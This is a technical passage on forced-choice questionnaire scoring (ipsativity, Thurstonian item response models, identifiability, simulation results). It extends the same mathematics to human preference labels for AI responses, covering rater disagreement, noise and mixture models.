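The average correlation between the scores is then −1 for two traits, −0.5 for three, −0.33 for four and −0.03 for thirty, however the traits are really related. The *Study of Values* has six scales, which give 15 correlations. Clemans counts 13 negative correlations in the manual's figures for men and 11 in those for women.

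Ipsative scores can lose all information about how the traits are related. Clemans takes absolute scores with equal variances and subtracts each person's own average. If every pair of the K traits has the same correlation, the resulting scores all correlate at exactly −1/(K−1), whatever the original correlation was. Someone who finds that five scales all correlate at −0.25 cannot tell whether the underlying traits are unrelated or correlate at 0.9.

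The same argument applies to anything outside the test that the scores are meant to predict, such as job performance. If Z is the outside measure, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Cov}(S_k,Z)=\operatorname{Cov}(C,Z)=0,$$

so every positive relationship must come with a negative one elsewhere. Clemans shows the effect with real data from 129 students at the University of Washington, who took six ability tests. The table gives each test's correlation with the students' grades, before and after Clemans made the scores ipsative.

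| Test | Original scores | Ipsative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Mechanical knowledge | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Spelling | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Social studies | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.31 | −0.02 |

Mechanical knowledge has almost no relationship with grades, but its ipsative score seems to predict poor ones. This is because subtracting a student's average makes the other five tests, which do predict grades, count negatively in the score. Mathematics seems irrelevant when its score is ipsative. The best weighted combination of all six tests correlates 0.59 with grades using the original scores and 0.47 using the ipsative ones. The original social studies score alone predicts grades better than all six ipsative scores together.

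### The dispute over selection

These results matter most when an employer uses the scores to choose between applicants. Lou Hicks explained in 1970 that a group of scientists could have a low average on an aesthetic scale simply because their theoretical scores were very high, so the low average would not show that scientists care less about beauty than other people do. In 1988 Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn argued that ipsative scores make comparisons between people meaningless. They also thought that the tests' published reliabilities were too high and that some of the tests' correlations with outside measures were spurious.

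Defenders replied that the problem becomes small when a test measures many traits. Peter Saville and Eric Willson reported in 1991 that ipsative scores from simulated answers had a reliability of 0.96 with 32 uncorrelated traits, and lower reliability with fewer traits. Helen Baron added in 1996 that with 30 or more relatively independent traits, fewer than one person in 100 million would be above average on every trait or below average on every trait. People like Ruth and Carl would then be very rare, and ipsative scores would rank most respondents in nearly the right order on each trait.

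The arithmetic is sound if the traits are independent. The chance that 30 independent traits all fall on the same side of the average is about one in 540 million. A formula in Clemans's monograph also shows how closely ipsative scores can follow the absolute ones. If every pair of traits has correlation a, and the scores contain no noise, the correlation between a person's absolute and ipsative scores on a trait is

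$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(1-a)}{K}}.$$

For 32 uncorrelated traits this is 0.98, and its square is 0.97. If reliability means the squared correlation with a person's true level, Saville and Willson's reliability of 0.96 is close to the maximum possible.

But the formula also shows how much the defence depends on independence:

| Number of traits | Uncorrelated | All correlated at 0.3 | All correlated at 0.5 |
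|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Averaging a person's traits cancels out what is particular to each one but keeps what they have in common, so subtracting that average removes the common part. The chance that a person is on the same side of the population average on all of 30 normally distributed traits is one in 540 million if the traits are independent, but rises to about one in 100 if every pair correlates at 0.3.

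Real traits lie between these cases. Brown and Bartram, who worked for the publisher of the Occupational Personality Questionnaire, report that its forced-choice and rating versions put people in very similar orders on its 32 scales. They concede that nobody can score very high or very low on all 32, and that the forced-choice version needed 13 statements per scale, while the rating version needed only six to eight. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested the defence in simulations and found that classical scores remain partly ipsative even with 30 traits, far more than most personality theories have.

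A better argument for the format is that direct ratings also have faults. Clemans cites a 1960 study by R. D. Talbott, which compared a forced-choice questionnaire with rating scales that a colleague had designed to measure the same traits directly. The forced-choice scores predicted eight out of ten outcomes better. Losing the overall level can evidently do less harm than the faults of a particular set of ratings, but the level still can't be recovered.

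### The scoring rule and the missing information

The dispute involves two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the scoring rule creates the constraint, and the other is that the choices contain too little information about absolute levels under any scoring rule.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that counting treats relative positions as if they were absolute ratings. A perfectly consistent respondent may rank the same statement top in one block and bottom in another because its rivals are different. Counting gives the statement two points in the first block and none in the second, without taking the rivals into account. A scoring method that models each comparison can therefore get more information from the same answers.

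But no scoring method can separate Ruth from Carl. If we leave out the openness scale, the total of the other three scales can vary between respondents, but Ruth and Carl still have the same scores. Clemans proves that dropping any one scale from an ipsative set does not change how well the set predicts an outside measure, because the missing score can always be calculated from the others. A varying total is therefore not evidence that the scores measure absolute levels.

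The questionnaire needs different comparisons to separate Ruth from Carl. Suppose a block pairs "I check my work twice" with "I lose my temper easily", which indicates low emotional stability. Ruth's utilities for the two statements are 2.0 and −1.5, so she chooses the first. Carl's are −0.5 and 1.0, so he chooses the second. The answers depend on the sum of the two traits instead of their difference. Even simple counting can use this information if choosing the second statement subtracts a point from emotional stability, and the resulting scores are only partially ipsative.

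*Equally keyed items*, whose factor loadings have the same sign, provide much less information about such sums. Thurstonian item response models can extract some if the loadings differ in size. In Ruth and Carl's blocks the loadings were all equal, so the responses contained no information about the sums.

Mixing the signs makes a questionnaire easier to fake, because any applicant can see that it is better to check one's work than to lose one's temper. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found this trade-off in 49 samples with matching forced-choice and rating measures. Scores from summed points were more ipsative than scores from item response models, consistent with the first claim. But the models fully removed ipsativity only when some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability, which supports the second claim. The more ipsative tests were less valid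 as measures of their traits but harder to fake.

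## Thurstonian item response models: when forced choices recover absolute levels

Point counting gives every statement the same credit, however well it reflects its trait. Item response models weight each answer by how strongly the statements depend on their traits. This weighting can be enough to tell Ruth from Carl even when every statement is flattering, but researchers who simulated different questionnaires have disagreed about how well it works.

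### From traits to choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, keep Thurstone's rule that people choose the option with the higher utility, and add an account of where the utility comes from. If statement i measures trait a, its utility for someone with level $\eta_a$ on that trait is

$$t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i\eta_a + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the statement's average utility, $\lambda_i$ is its factor loading and $\varepsilon_i$ is normal noise with variance $\psi_i^2$. If statement k measures trait b, a person prefers i to k with probability

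$$P(i \succ k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k+\lambda_i\eta_a-\lambda_k\eta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2}}\right).$$

In the *Thurstonian item response model*, a block of three statements gives three pairwise comparisons. Comparisons that share a statement also share its noise, so the model lets their errors correlate.

Suppose a block pairs a statement about conscientiousness with one about emotional stability. Both statements have the same average utility, and each utility has a variance of 1 across the population, so a statement with loading λ has a noise variance of 1 − λ². Ruth's levels on the two traits are 2.0 and 1.5, and Carl's are −0.5 and −1.0. The table shows how often each of them would choose the conscientiousness statement.

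| Loadings (conscientiousness, stability) | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 86% | 52% |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | over 99.9% | 8% |

When the loadings are equal, the choice depends only on the gap between the two traits, which is the same for Ruth and Carl. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, conscientiousness counts nearly twice as much as stability, so being high on both traits favours the first statement. When the loadings have opposite signs, as they do when one statement is "I lose my temper easily", the choice depends on the sum of the traits.

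### What makes the levels identifiable

One percentage cannot determine two traits. *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown, 2016) gives the general condition. It uses a matrix with one row for each pair, with $\lambda_i$ in the column for trait a, $-\lambda_k$ in the column for trait b and zeros elsewhere. The answers identify every trait's level if no column is a weighted sum of the others. This is the spanning condition for known criteria in another form, since it requires that any change in a person's traits changes at least one pair's lead.

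The condition fails if the loadings are equal within every block, because a person's traits can then all rise by the same amount without affecting the answers. It also fails if all statements for a trait have the same loading, even when loadings differ between traits. Suppose every conscientiousness statement has a loading of 0.9 and every stability statement has a loading of 0.5. Someone with levels of 2.5 and 2.4 would answer exactly like Ruth, because both have a lead of 1.05. To identify the levels, the ratio of the loadings has to change from pair to pair.

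The model also needs some conventions, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set each trait's population mean to 0 and variance to 1, which puts scores in standard deviations from the average person. The traits can correlate freely. In each block of three or more statements, they fix one noise variance. In a questionnaire of pairs, loadings, like a rater's weights, are identifiable only relative to the noise, so they set each pair's total noise variance to 1. If there are only two traits, every pair involves both, so the axes can rotate unless the analyst also fixes two loadings.

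### Statements that can be too strong or too weak

In 2005 Stephen Stark, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Fritz Drasgow published a different way to get absolute levels from pairs, the Multi-Unidimensional Pairwise Preference (MUPP) model. Brown compares such models by block format, how utility depends on traits, and the rule by which people choose. The Thurstonian model accepts blocks of any size and assumes that utility rises or falls steadily with the trait, with normally distributed noise. MUPP takes only pairs, uses ideal points and, as Brown shows, follows a Bradley–Terry rule.

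Their model supposes that people first consider each statement alone. Anyone who would accept both statements or reject both has to think again until they accept exactly one. If someone accepts i with probability $p_i$ and k with probability $p_k$, they choose i with probability

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_k)}{p_i(1-p_k)+(1-p_i)p_k}.$$

For example, if the person accepts the first statement 80 percent of the time and the second 60 percent of the time, they choose the first 73 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability if each statement's strength equals the odds of accepting it, here 4 and 1.5.

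In an ideal-point model, a statement appeals most to people whose trait level matches its own. Suppose one statement describes someone one standard deviation more conscientious than average, and another describes someone one standard deviation more stable than average. Ruth is 1.0 standard deviations from the first and 0.5 from the second, so she tends to choose the stability statement. Carl is 1.5 from the first and 2.0 from the second, so he tends to choose the conscientiousness statement. The pair distinguishes Ruth from Carl even though the statements are equally strong and equally flattering. Brown shows that, in a simple version of the model, trait levels are identifiable if the statements' locations vary between pairs.

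Fitting such a model is harder. Brown wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet estimated the statement parameters of a multidimensional ideal-point model from real forced choices. Test makers instead estimated these parameters from trials in which people judged one statement at a time. But *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model* (Frick, 2025) points to evidence that a statement's parameters can change with the other statements in its block. It recommends choosing whole blocks instead of rearranging their statements into new ones.

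### How much a pair reveals about overall level

Levels can be identifiable in principle and still need an impractical number of answers. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, measures this with Fisher information, which is roughly one divided by the variance of a good estimate. Suppose first that we could observe the exact difference between two utilities. Raising both traits by one unit changes that difference by $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$. A pair's information about the average of the two traits is therefore

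$$\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}{\psi_1^2+\psi_2^2},$$

and its information about the gap between them is

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)^2}{4(\psi_1^2+\psi_2^2)}.$$

| Loadings | Information about the average | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 3.56 | 0 |

A binary choice gives only the sign of the difference. It keeps 64 percent of the information in that difference if the person is equally likely to choose either statement, 13 percent if one statement leads by two standard deviations of the noise, and 1.5 percent if it leads by three. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of an average person's two traits with a standard error of 0.5, using pairs of equally popular statements. We need about 37 pairs with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, with the higher loading on each trait equally often, but only two pairs with loadings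 of 0.8 and −0.8.

But mixed pairs alone would not measure the gap. Bürkner proves that in a symmetrical questionnaire the best design makes half the pairs equally keyed and half unequally keyed, with all loadings as large as possible in absolute value. In an example with five traits, 20 pairs and loadings of up to 0.8, the average standard error is 0.37 for this design and 0.73 for the best equally keyed one. Both figures assume we can observe exact utility differences, so binary choices would give larger errors.

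### What the prior fills in

Scoring programs usually combine a person's answers with a prior, the distribution of traits in the population. If the answers contain no information about overall level, the estimate of that level comes entirely from the prior. Suppose Ruth and Carl answer so many equally loaded blocks that we know the gaps between their four traits exactly. If the traits are independent, the most probable levels for both of them are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Although the model is normative, these scores are fully ipsative because they add up to zero for everyone.

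When the answers give only some information about a person's overall level, the scores are *partly ipsative*. The average of four independent traits has a variance of one quarter in the population, so the prior contributes information of 4. If the answers also contribute 4, the estimate is on average halfway between the person's true average and zero. Ruth's average of 1.25 becomes about 0.63 and Carl's of −1.25 becomes about −0.63, which halves the difference between them.

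As with point counting, the loss is small when the traits are many and nearly independent, and larger when they are positively correlated. Squaring the correlation in Clemans's formula gives the reliability of the scores when the answers determine the gaps exactly but contain no information about overall level.

### Simulations with two to thirty traits

This benchmark explains much of what researchers have found with simulated respondents. The next table compares it with results from Brown and Maydeu-Olivares for two traits, and from Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, for three or more. All the simulations drew loadings with magnitudes between 0.65 and 0.95. The two-trait questionnaires had 24 pairs. The others used blocks of three, with 27 blocks per trait for three or five traits and nine blocks per trait for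 30 traits.

| Traits | Correlation between traits | Benchmark with no information on overall level | Reliability, equally keyed | Reliability, mixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
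| 30 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Equally keyed questionnaires stay fairly close to the benchmark in most rows. Where they exceed it, differences between the loadings supply some information about overall level. The mixed questionnaires do not have this limit, and correlation between the traits hardly affects them.

More comparisons of the same kind add little once the gaps are well measured. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares arranged 60 statements about five traits into pairs, threes or fours, which gave 30, 60 or 90 comparisons. With mixed keys, average reliability rose from 0.79 with pairs to 0.86 with threes and 0.89 with fours. With equal keys, it rose from 0.68 with pairs to 0.75 with threes and was still 0.75 with fours.

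The usual method overestimated reliability for the equally keyed blocks of three and four, giving averages of 0.87 and 0.91 when the true figure was 0.75 for both. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain that information is very high for people whose traits are at similar levels and close to zero for others, so an average over people is misleading. Frick describes a separate problem with larger blocks. Scoring usually treats the comparisons within a block as independent, which makes the standard errors too small unless the score is the peak of the posterior distribution, the estimator that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used.

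### Why the verdicts differ

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded that 20 blocks of three could measure five traits well enough. But the average correlation between their traits was close to zero, partly because one trait was neuroticism, which correlated negatively with most of the others. They note that scoring it as emotional stability would make the average correlation positive and recovery much worse. Scoring it as neuroticism, though, means that an equally keyed pair of statements about neuroticism and conscientiousness sets an unflattering statement against a flattering one, so changing the trait's name does not remove the conflict between measuring overall level and resisting faking.

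Bürkner and colleagues judged five equally keyed traits to be too few. Using trait correlations from a real personality inventory and 27 blocks per trait, they reached a reliability of 0.85, but the typical error was still 0.40 standard deviations. Scores for five independent traits also had an average correlation of −0.19 instead of zero, close to the −0.25 that fully ipsative scores would show.

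With 30 traits and correlations from an occupational questionnaire, Bürkner and colleagues obtained a reliability of 0.91 and a typical error of 0.30. They concluded that the model can work without mixed keys if it measures enough traits. When all 30 traits had a true correlation of 0.3, however, reliability fell to 0.70 and the estimated correlations averaged about zero. They considered this condition unrealistic. They ran each 30-trait condition only once because fitting the model took days.

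Schulte and colleagues then tested 5 to 30 traits with weaker statements, using loadings from the norm sample of a German inventory, which averaged 0.5. A statement with a loading of 0.5 has one-third as much trait variance as noise variance, compared with 1.8 times as much at a loading of 0.8. With the inventory's loadings, realistic trait correlations and equal keys, the typical error never fell below 0.46 standard deviations, even with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents. Point counting gave 0.67 in the same condition. With high loadings, ten equally keyed traits were enough for a reliability of 0.8.

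Schulte and colleagues also found that the model's scores remained partly ipsative with 30 equally keyed traits. This is consistent with the high reliabilities in the earlier study. The benchmark for 30 independent traits is 0.97, so each trait score can be almost perfect even if the questionnaire gives no information about anyone's overall level. Reliability shows whether we can rank people on a single trait. Testing whether the scores recover overall levels requires comparing people's true and estimated averages across all the traits, as Schulte and colleagues did.

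Bürkner's calculations show that when a questionnaire has equally keyed items, few traits and small differences in loadings, its scores have the largest errors for people who are high on every trait or low on every trait. Employers need accurate scores for these people if they want to find outstanding applicants or screen out very weak ones.

### A design that could be good enough

Bürkner describes one set of conditions under which equally keyed pairs could reach a reliability above 0.8: ten traits, some of them negatively correlated, 90 pairs, an average loading of 0.8 and a difference of 0.2 between the loadings in each pair. Respondents would also have to answer on a five-point scale showing how strongly they prefer one statement. In Bürkner's example, such answers keep about 65 percent of the information in the exact utility difference, compared with about 13 percent for binary choices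 between two statements and 39 percent for rankings of three, so the result doesn't show that 90 binary choices would be enough. It also assumes that the loadings are known.

Wider differences in loading would provide more information about overall level, and on some measures the best partner for a strong statement is a neutral one, which depends on none of the traits. Bürkner advises against such pairings. People would still differ in how much they liked the neutral statement, for reasons the model leaves out, and those differences would affect their scores. It may also be hard to find a neutral statement as flattering as the strong one.

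If the questionnaire cannot get longer, adding traits also makes each trait's score noisier, because each trait appears in fewer pairs. When Bürkner held the total number of pairs fixed, accuracy was highest with around ten traits if loading differences were small, and with somewhere between five and ten if they were larger.

### Forced choices and ratings from the same people

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also tried the model on 438 volunteers in the UK. In each of 20 blocks covering five traits, participants rated three statements on a five-point scale and then chose the ones most and least like them. Half the comparisons had mixed keys. Correlations between scores from the two formats ranged from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.82 for extraversion. Estimated reliabilities were 0.60 to 0.77 for the choices and 0.78 to 0.84 for the ratings. The correlation between openness and agreeableness also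 differed between formats, at 0.41 in the ratings but only 0.15 in the choices. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares suggest that some people had inflated their ratings on both traits.

Schulte and colleagues cite three later comparisons, in which the average correlations between forced-choice scores and ratings were 0.62, 0.76 and 0.79. These correlations are little evidence that the scores recover overall level, because with five independent traits, even scores with no information about overall level could correlate at 0.89 with the true trait levels. Ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they include the response habits that forced choice removes.

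Studies that tried to predict other outcomes have had mixed results. Schulte and colleagues report that in a 2019 study by Fisher and co-authors, scores from the Thurstonian model had an average correlation of zero with job performance, while point-counting scores from the same questionnaire averaged 0.38. Wetzel and Frick found in another 2019 study that forced choices and ratings predicted various outcomes about equally well.

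Most of these studies used people with little reason to fake, so the studies could not show the forced-choice format's main advantage. The exception is Brown, Inceoglu and Lin's 2017 study of workplace feedback. Forced-choice scores were more valid than ordinary ratings in that study, though ratings did equally well once the researchers modelled rater bias separately. However, the outcome measure was also a forced-choice test, which may have favoured the forced-choice scores.

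Some evidence suggests that people choose the way the model assumes. In a study by Sass and colleagues, participants who thought aloud compared the statements in a block two at a time, and 76 percent of them said they had no difficulty keeping all three statements in mind. The model may describe choices in larger blocks less well, since a block of four involves six comparisons instead of three.

### From questionnaires to preference labels

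None of these studies is about labels on AI responses, so applying their results to such labels is an inference from the shared mathematics. The table lists the correspondences.

| Forced-choice questionnaire | Preference labels |
|---|---|
| Trait levels of a respondent | Weights of a rater |
| Factor loadings of the statements | Criterion levels of the responses |
| Equally keyed pair with equal loadings | Pair that trades one criterion evenly for another |
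| Pair with opposite keys | Pair in which one response is better on both criteria |

If a rater's weights all rise by the same amount, the lead of one response over another changes by that amount times the sum of the differences in criterion level. In an even trade the differences add up to zero, so nothing changes. Take the two raters from the earlier example, one with weights of 1.7 on accuracy and 1.3 on warmth, the other with 0.7 and 0.3. With logistic noise, they prefer the first response in each pair this often:

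| Difference in (accuracy, warmth) | Weights (1.7, 1.3) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 60% | 60% |
| (2, −1) | 89% | 75% |
| (1, 1) | 95% | 73% |

The first pair cannot distinguish the raters, just as equally loaded statements could not distinguish Ruth from Carl. The second pair, an uneven trade, can distinguish them, and so can the third, where one response is better on both criteria. A dataset with only even trades would leave the raters' overall level of concern unknown, even with many labels from each rater. A personalised reward model with a prior would then fill in each rater's level based on the other raters.

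Asking raters to compare a response with one that is better in every way is informative unless the gap is so large that everyone agrees. The gap can still be fairly large. With normal noise, a binary label gives the most information about how strongly a rater responds to a given kind of improvement when the rater picks the better response about 94 percent of the time. These pairs also lack the main drawback of mixed keys in a questionnaire, because raters are judging someone else's text and have less reason to present themselves well.

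The analogy is incomplete because a questionnaire writer knows which trait each statement measures, whereas a response has a level on every criterion. If nobody has measured those levels, the comparisons don't determine the rotation of the axes, so we cannot tell which pairs are even trades.

The other difference is that the Thurstonian item response model assumes each statement has the same amount of noise for every respondent, whereas some raters may judge more consistently than others. Large weights and low noise can produce the same labels. Even pairs in which one response is better on every criterion therefore show how much a rater cares only relative to that rater's own noise, unless some part of the utility is known to be equally large for all raters.

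## Pooled labels: disagreement between raters or noise within them

The methods for recovering hidden criteria depend on knowing which labels came from the same rater, and many preference datasets do not record this. Suppose 60 percent of the pooled labels on a pair of responses favour the first one, and nobody has measured the criterion levels. This could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the first response but wavers, that 60 percent of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other, or that 20 percent prefer it and the other 80 percent see no difference and pick at random. A developer would want to average out the wavering in the first case, might tailor responses to each group in the second, and would learn little from the pair in the third.

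### What a percentage determines

Saravanan and colleagues describe exactly what anonymous forced choices leave open. They score a strict preference for the first response as +1, a strict preference for the second as −1, and anything else, such as a tie or a refusal, as 0. For a given pair, let $m_r$ be the average score rater r would give if asked many times, and $n_r$ the probability that r has no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

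- μ, the average of $m_r$, is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of $m_r$ between raters, is lasting disagreement.
- α, the average of $n_r$, is how often raters have no strict preference.

The theorem has four steps.

1. Raters who have no strict preference must still choose, and the theorem assumes they toss a fair coin. The coin adds nothing on average, so the share of labels for the first response is (1 + μ)/2. A 60/40 split therefore means that μ is 0.2.
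2. A rater's average score cannot be further from zero than $1-n_r$. Averaging over raters gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α.
3. Since $m_r$ lies between −1 and 1, its square is no larger than its absolute value, so the square is also at most $1-n_r$. The average of $m_r^2$ is τ + μ², which therefore cannot exceed 1 − α.
4. Every combination within these limits is possible. If all raters are alike, τ is zero. It reaches its maximum when a share α of raters never has a preference and everyone else always gives the same answer. Mixing these two populations produces every value in between.

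The labels therefore fix μ and leave the region

$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

After a 60/40 split, α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ anything up to 0.96 − α, however many labels there are. A 95/5 split leaves much less room, with α at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19 − α. An even split leaves the most, and three very different populations can produce it:

| Raters | τ | α | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if allowed |
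|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waver between strict preferences | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Asking the same rater twice picks out the firm camps. The scores of two different raters have an average product of μ², whereas two scores from one rater have an average product of μ² + τ. Two answers disagree with probability one half of (1 − their average product), so

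$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In population S, a rater who compares a and b twice changes their answer 21 percent of the time, while two different raters disagree 50 percent of the time. This 29-point gap gives a τ of 0.58. In population H, a rater changes their answer half the time, so τ is zero. Raters in S are less decided between a and c, where they change their answer 39 percent of the time and τ is 0.21.

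Allowing raters to answer "no preference" gives α directly, as the share who do so. Repeats and abstentions together determine all three quantities.

The formula for repeats assumes that a rater's tastes stay the same between the two answers and that the answers are otherwise independent. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. The assumption that raters with no preference choose as if by a fair coin also matters. If 20 percent of raters have no preference and all of them pick the longer response, while the others split evenly, the result is a 60/40 split even though raters overall favor neither response.

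Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labels that obey these assumptions. They created pairs that called for averaging out noise, for personalising or for asking again, and gave all three kinds the same percentages. With only 512 forced choices per pair, the method did little better than guessing at the right action. Adding repeats let it identify the pairs that called for personalising, and adding abstentions let it identify those that called for asking again. It needed both to identify all three kinds. These results confirm the algebra but do not show that real raters behave as assumed.

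The sample sizes needed for a guarantee are also large. With the simulated settings, a single pair needs about 9,000 repeats for 95 percent confidence, but the simulations used at most 64. Estimating the average τ over many pairs is more practical because the formula also holds for averages, so each pair needs only a few repeats.

### How often real raters agree

Using the formula on real data requires measuring both kinds of disagreement on the same pairs. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed language processing research in *Consistency is Key* and found that studies rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Figures for agreement between annotators are easier to find. *DMoERM* (2024) puts this agreement at 60 to 75 percent for human preference labels, citing work from 2019 to 2023.

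Another measurement of same-rater agreement falls in the same range. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent where they had first called one response "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". This 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points and could be chance. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels.

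Same-rater agreement also limits how well any model can predict labels. If raters give their more likely answer 85 percent of the time, a rater's two answers to the same comparison match about 74 percent of the time. Even a model with perfect information about each rater could then correctly predict only about 85 percent of the "much better" labels; the study's reward model predicted 72.8 percent. The limit could be somewhat higher, because the study counted a switch to "about the same" as a change.

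The participants judged different pairs, so the study has no figure for agreement between raters to compare with the 68 percent. If annotators in the older datasets were no more consistent than these participants, much of the disagreement between them could be noise, but subtracting figures from different tasks would not show how much.

*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports both figures for a narrower task, in which raters chose the better of two annotations of the causal relations in a text. Raters agreed with themselves 90.5 percent of the time. They were unanimous on half the samples, and majorities of 57 to 86 percent agreed on the rest. These majorities are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven raters. If so, two raters disagreed on 21 percent of samples on average, while one rater asked twice gave different answers 9.5 percent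 of the time. The formula then gives a τ of about 0.23, so slightly more than half of the disagreement between raters was lasting. But 90.5 percent could mean as few as 19 matches out of 21, so this calculation illustrates the method more than it provides a reliable estimate.

Similarity ratings show a wider gap. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale. Two annotators' overall ratings differed by at most one point 78 percent of the time. When annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Annotators evidently differed in lasting ways, though perhaps only in how they used the scale. Judging similarity is also a different task from stating a preference.

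Estimates of α also depend on how readily raters declare ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18 percent of the judgments kept after quality checks were "about the same". *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that individual annotators' tie rates ranged from 0 to 26 percent, and that those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A rater who never declares a tie may notice smaller differences than the others, or may dislike using that option.

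Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reason to doubt that the noise is balanced, like tosses of a fair coin. They cite research since the 1960s in which people answered survey questions they had no real opinion on, then gave almost unrelated answers months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing balanced noise would have moved the averages much less.

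They also warn that a rater can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will keep disagreeing with someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". In repeated ratings, this would appear as lasting disagreement, although clearer instructions might remove it.

### What a choice among three adds

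Anonymous choices among three responses can reveal a divided population, because S picks the compromise c less often than H does. A test at the 5 percent level needs about 280 such choices to detect the difference nine times out of ten. If each rater instead compares a and b twice, 27 raters are enough.

But choices among three options do not show whether the division lasts. In a population W (wavering), every rater cares only about accuracy on a random half of occasions and only about warmth on the rest.

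| | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose c from a, b and c | 24.5% | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| Give the same answer twice on a and b | 79% | 50% | 50% |

On any one occasion, half the raters in W judge like accuracy raters and half like warmth raters, so W and S give the same split of answers on every question that each rater answers only once. The two can be told apart only by asking the same raters the same question again. The distinction matters because knowing who the user is helps a developer in S but not in W.

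### Rater types from anonymous rankings

Population S has two types of rater. A *mixture model* assumes k types, each with its own score for every option and its own share of the population, and doesn't require measured criteria. Mixture models for rankings usually build on the *Plackett–Luce model*, which applies the logit model one place at a time. First place is a choice from all the options, second place from those that remain, and so on.

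*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that k types are not identifiable even from unlimited complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Identifying two types therefore requires at least four options, and the paper proves that four or more are enough.

A model is non-identifiable in this strict sense if even one mixture has an observationally equivalent rival. It is *generically identifiable* if the mixtures that have rivals take up no volume among all possible mixtures, as a line takes up no area on a page. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that many papers on these models never specify which sense they mean. With ten options, some mixtures of six types have rivals, so the six-type model fails the strict definition, but models with up to 24 types are generically identifiable.

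Zhao and colleagues apply this to Gormley and Murphy's 2008 analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Four types are not strictly identifiable from fewer than eight options, and the generic result requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that two types of rater are strictly identifiable without full rankings. It is enough for each rater to rank their top three, for some raters to rank their top two while others compare pairs, or for different raters to choose from sets of two, three and four.

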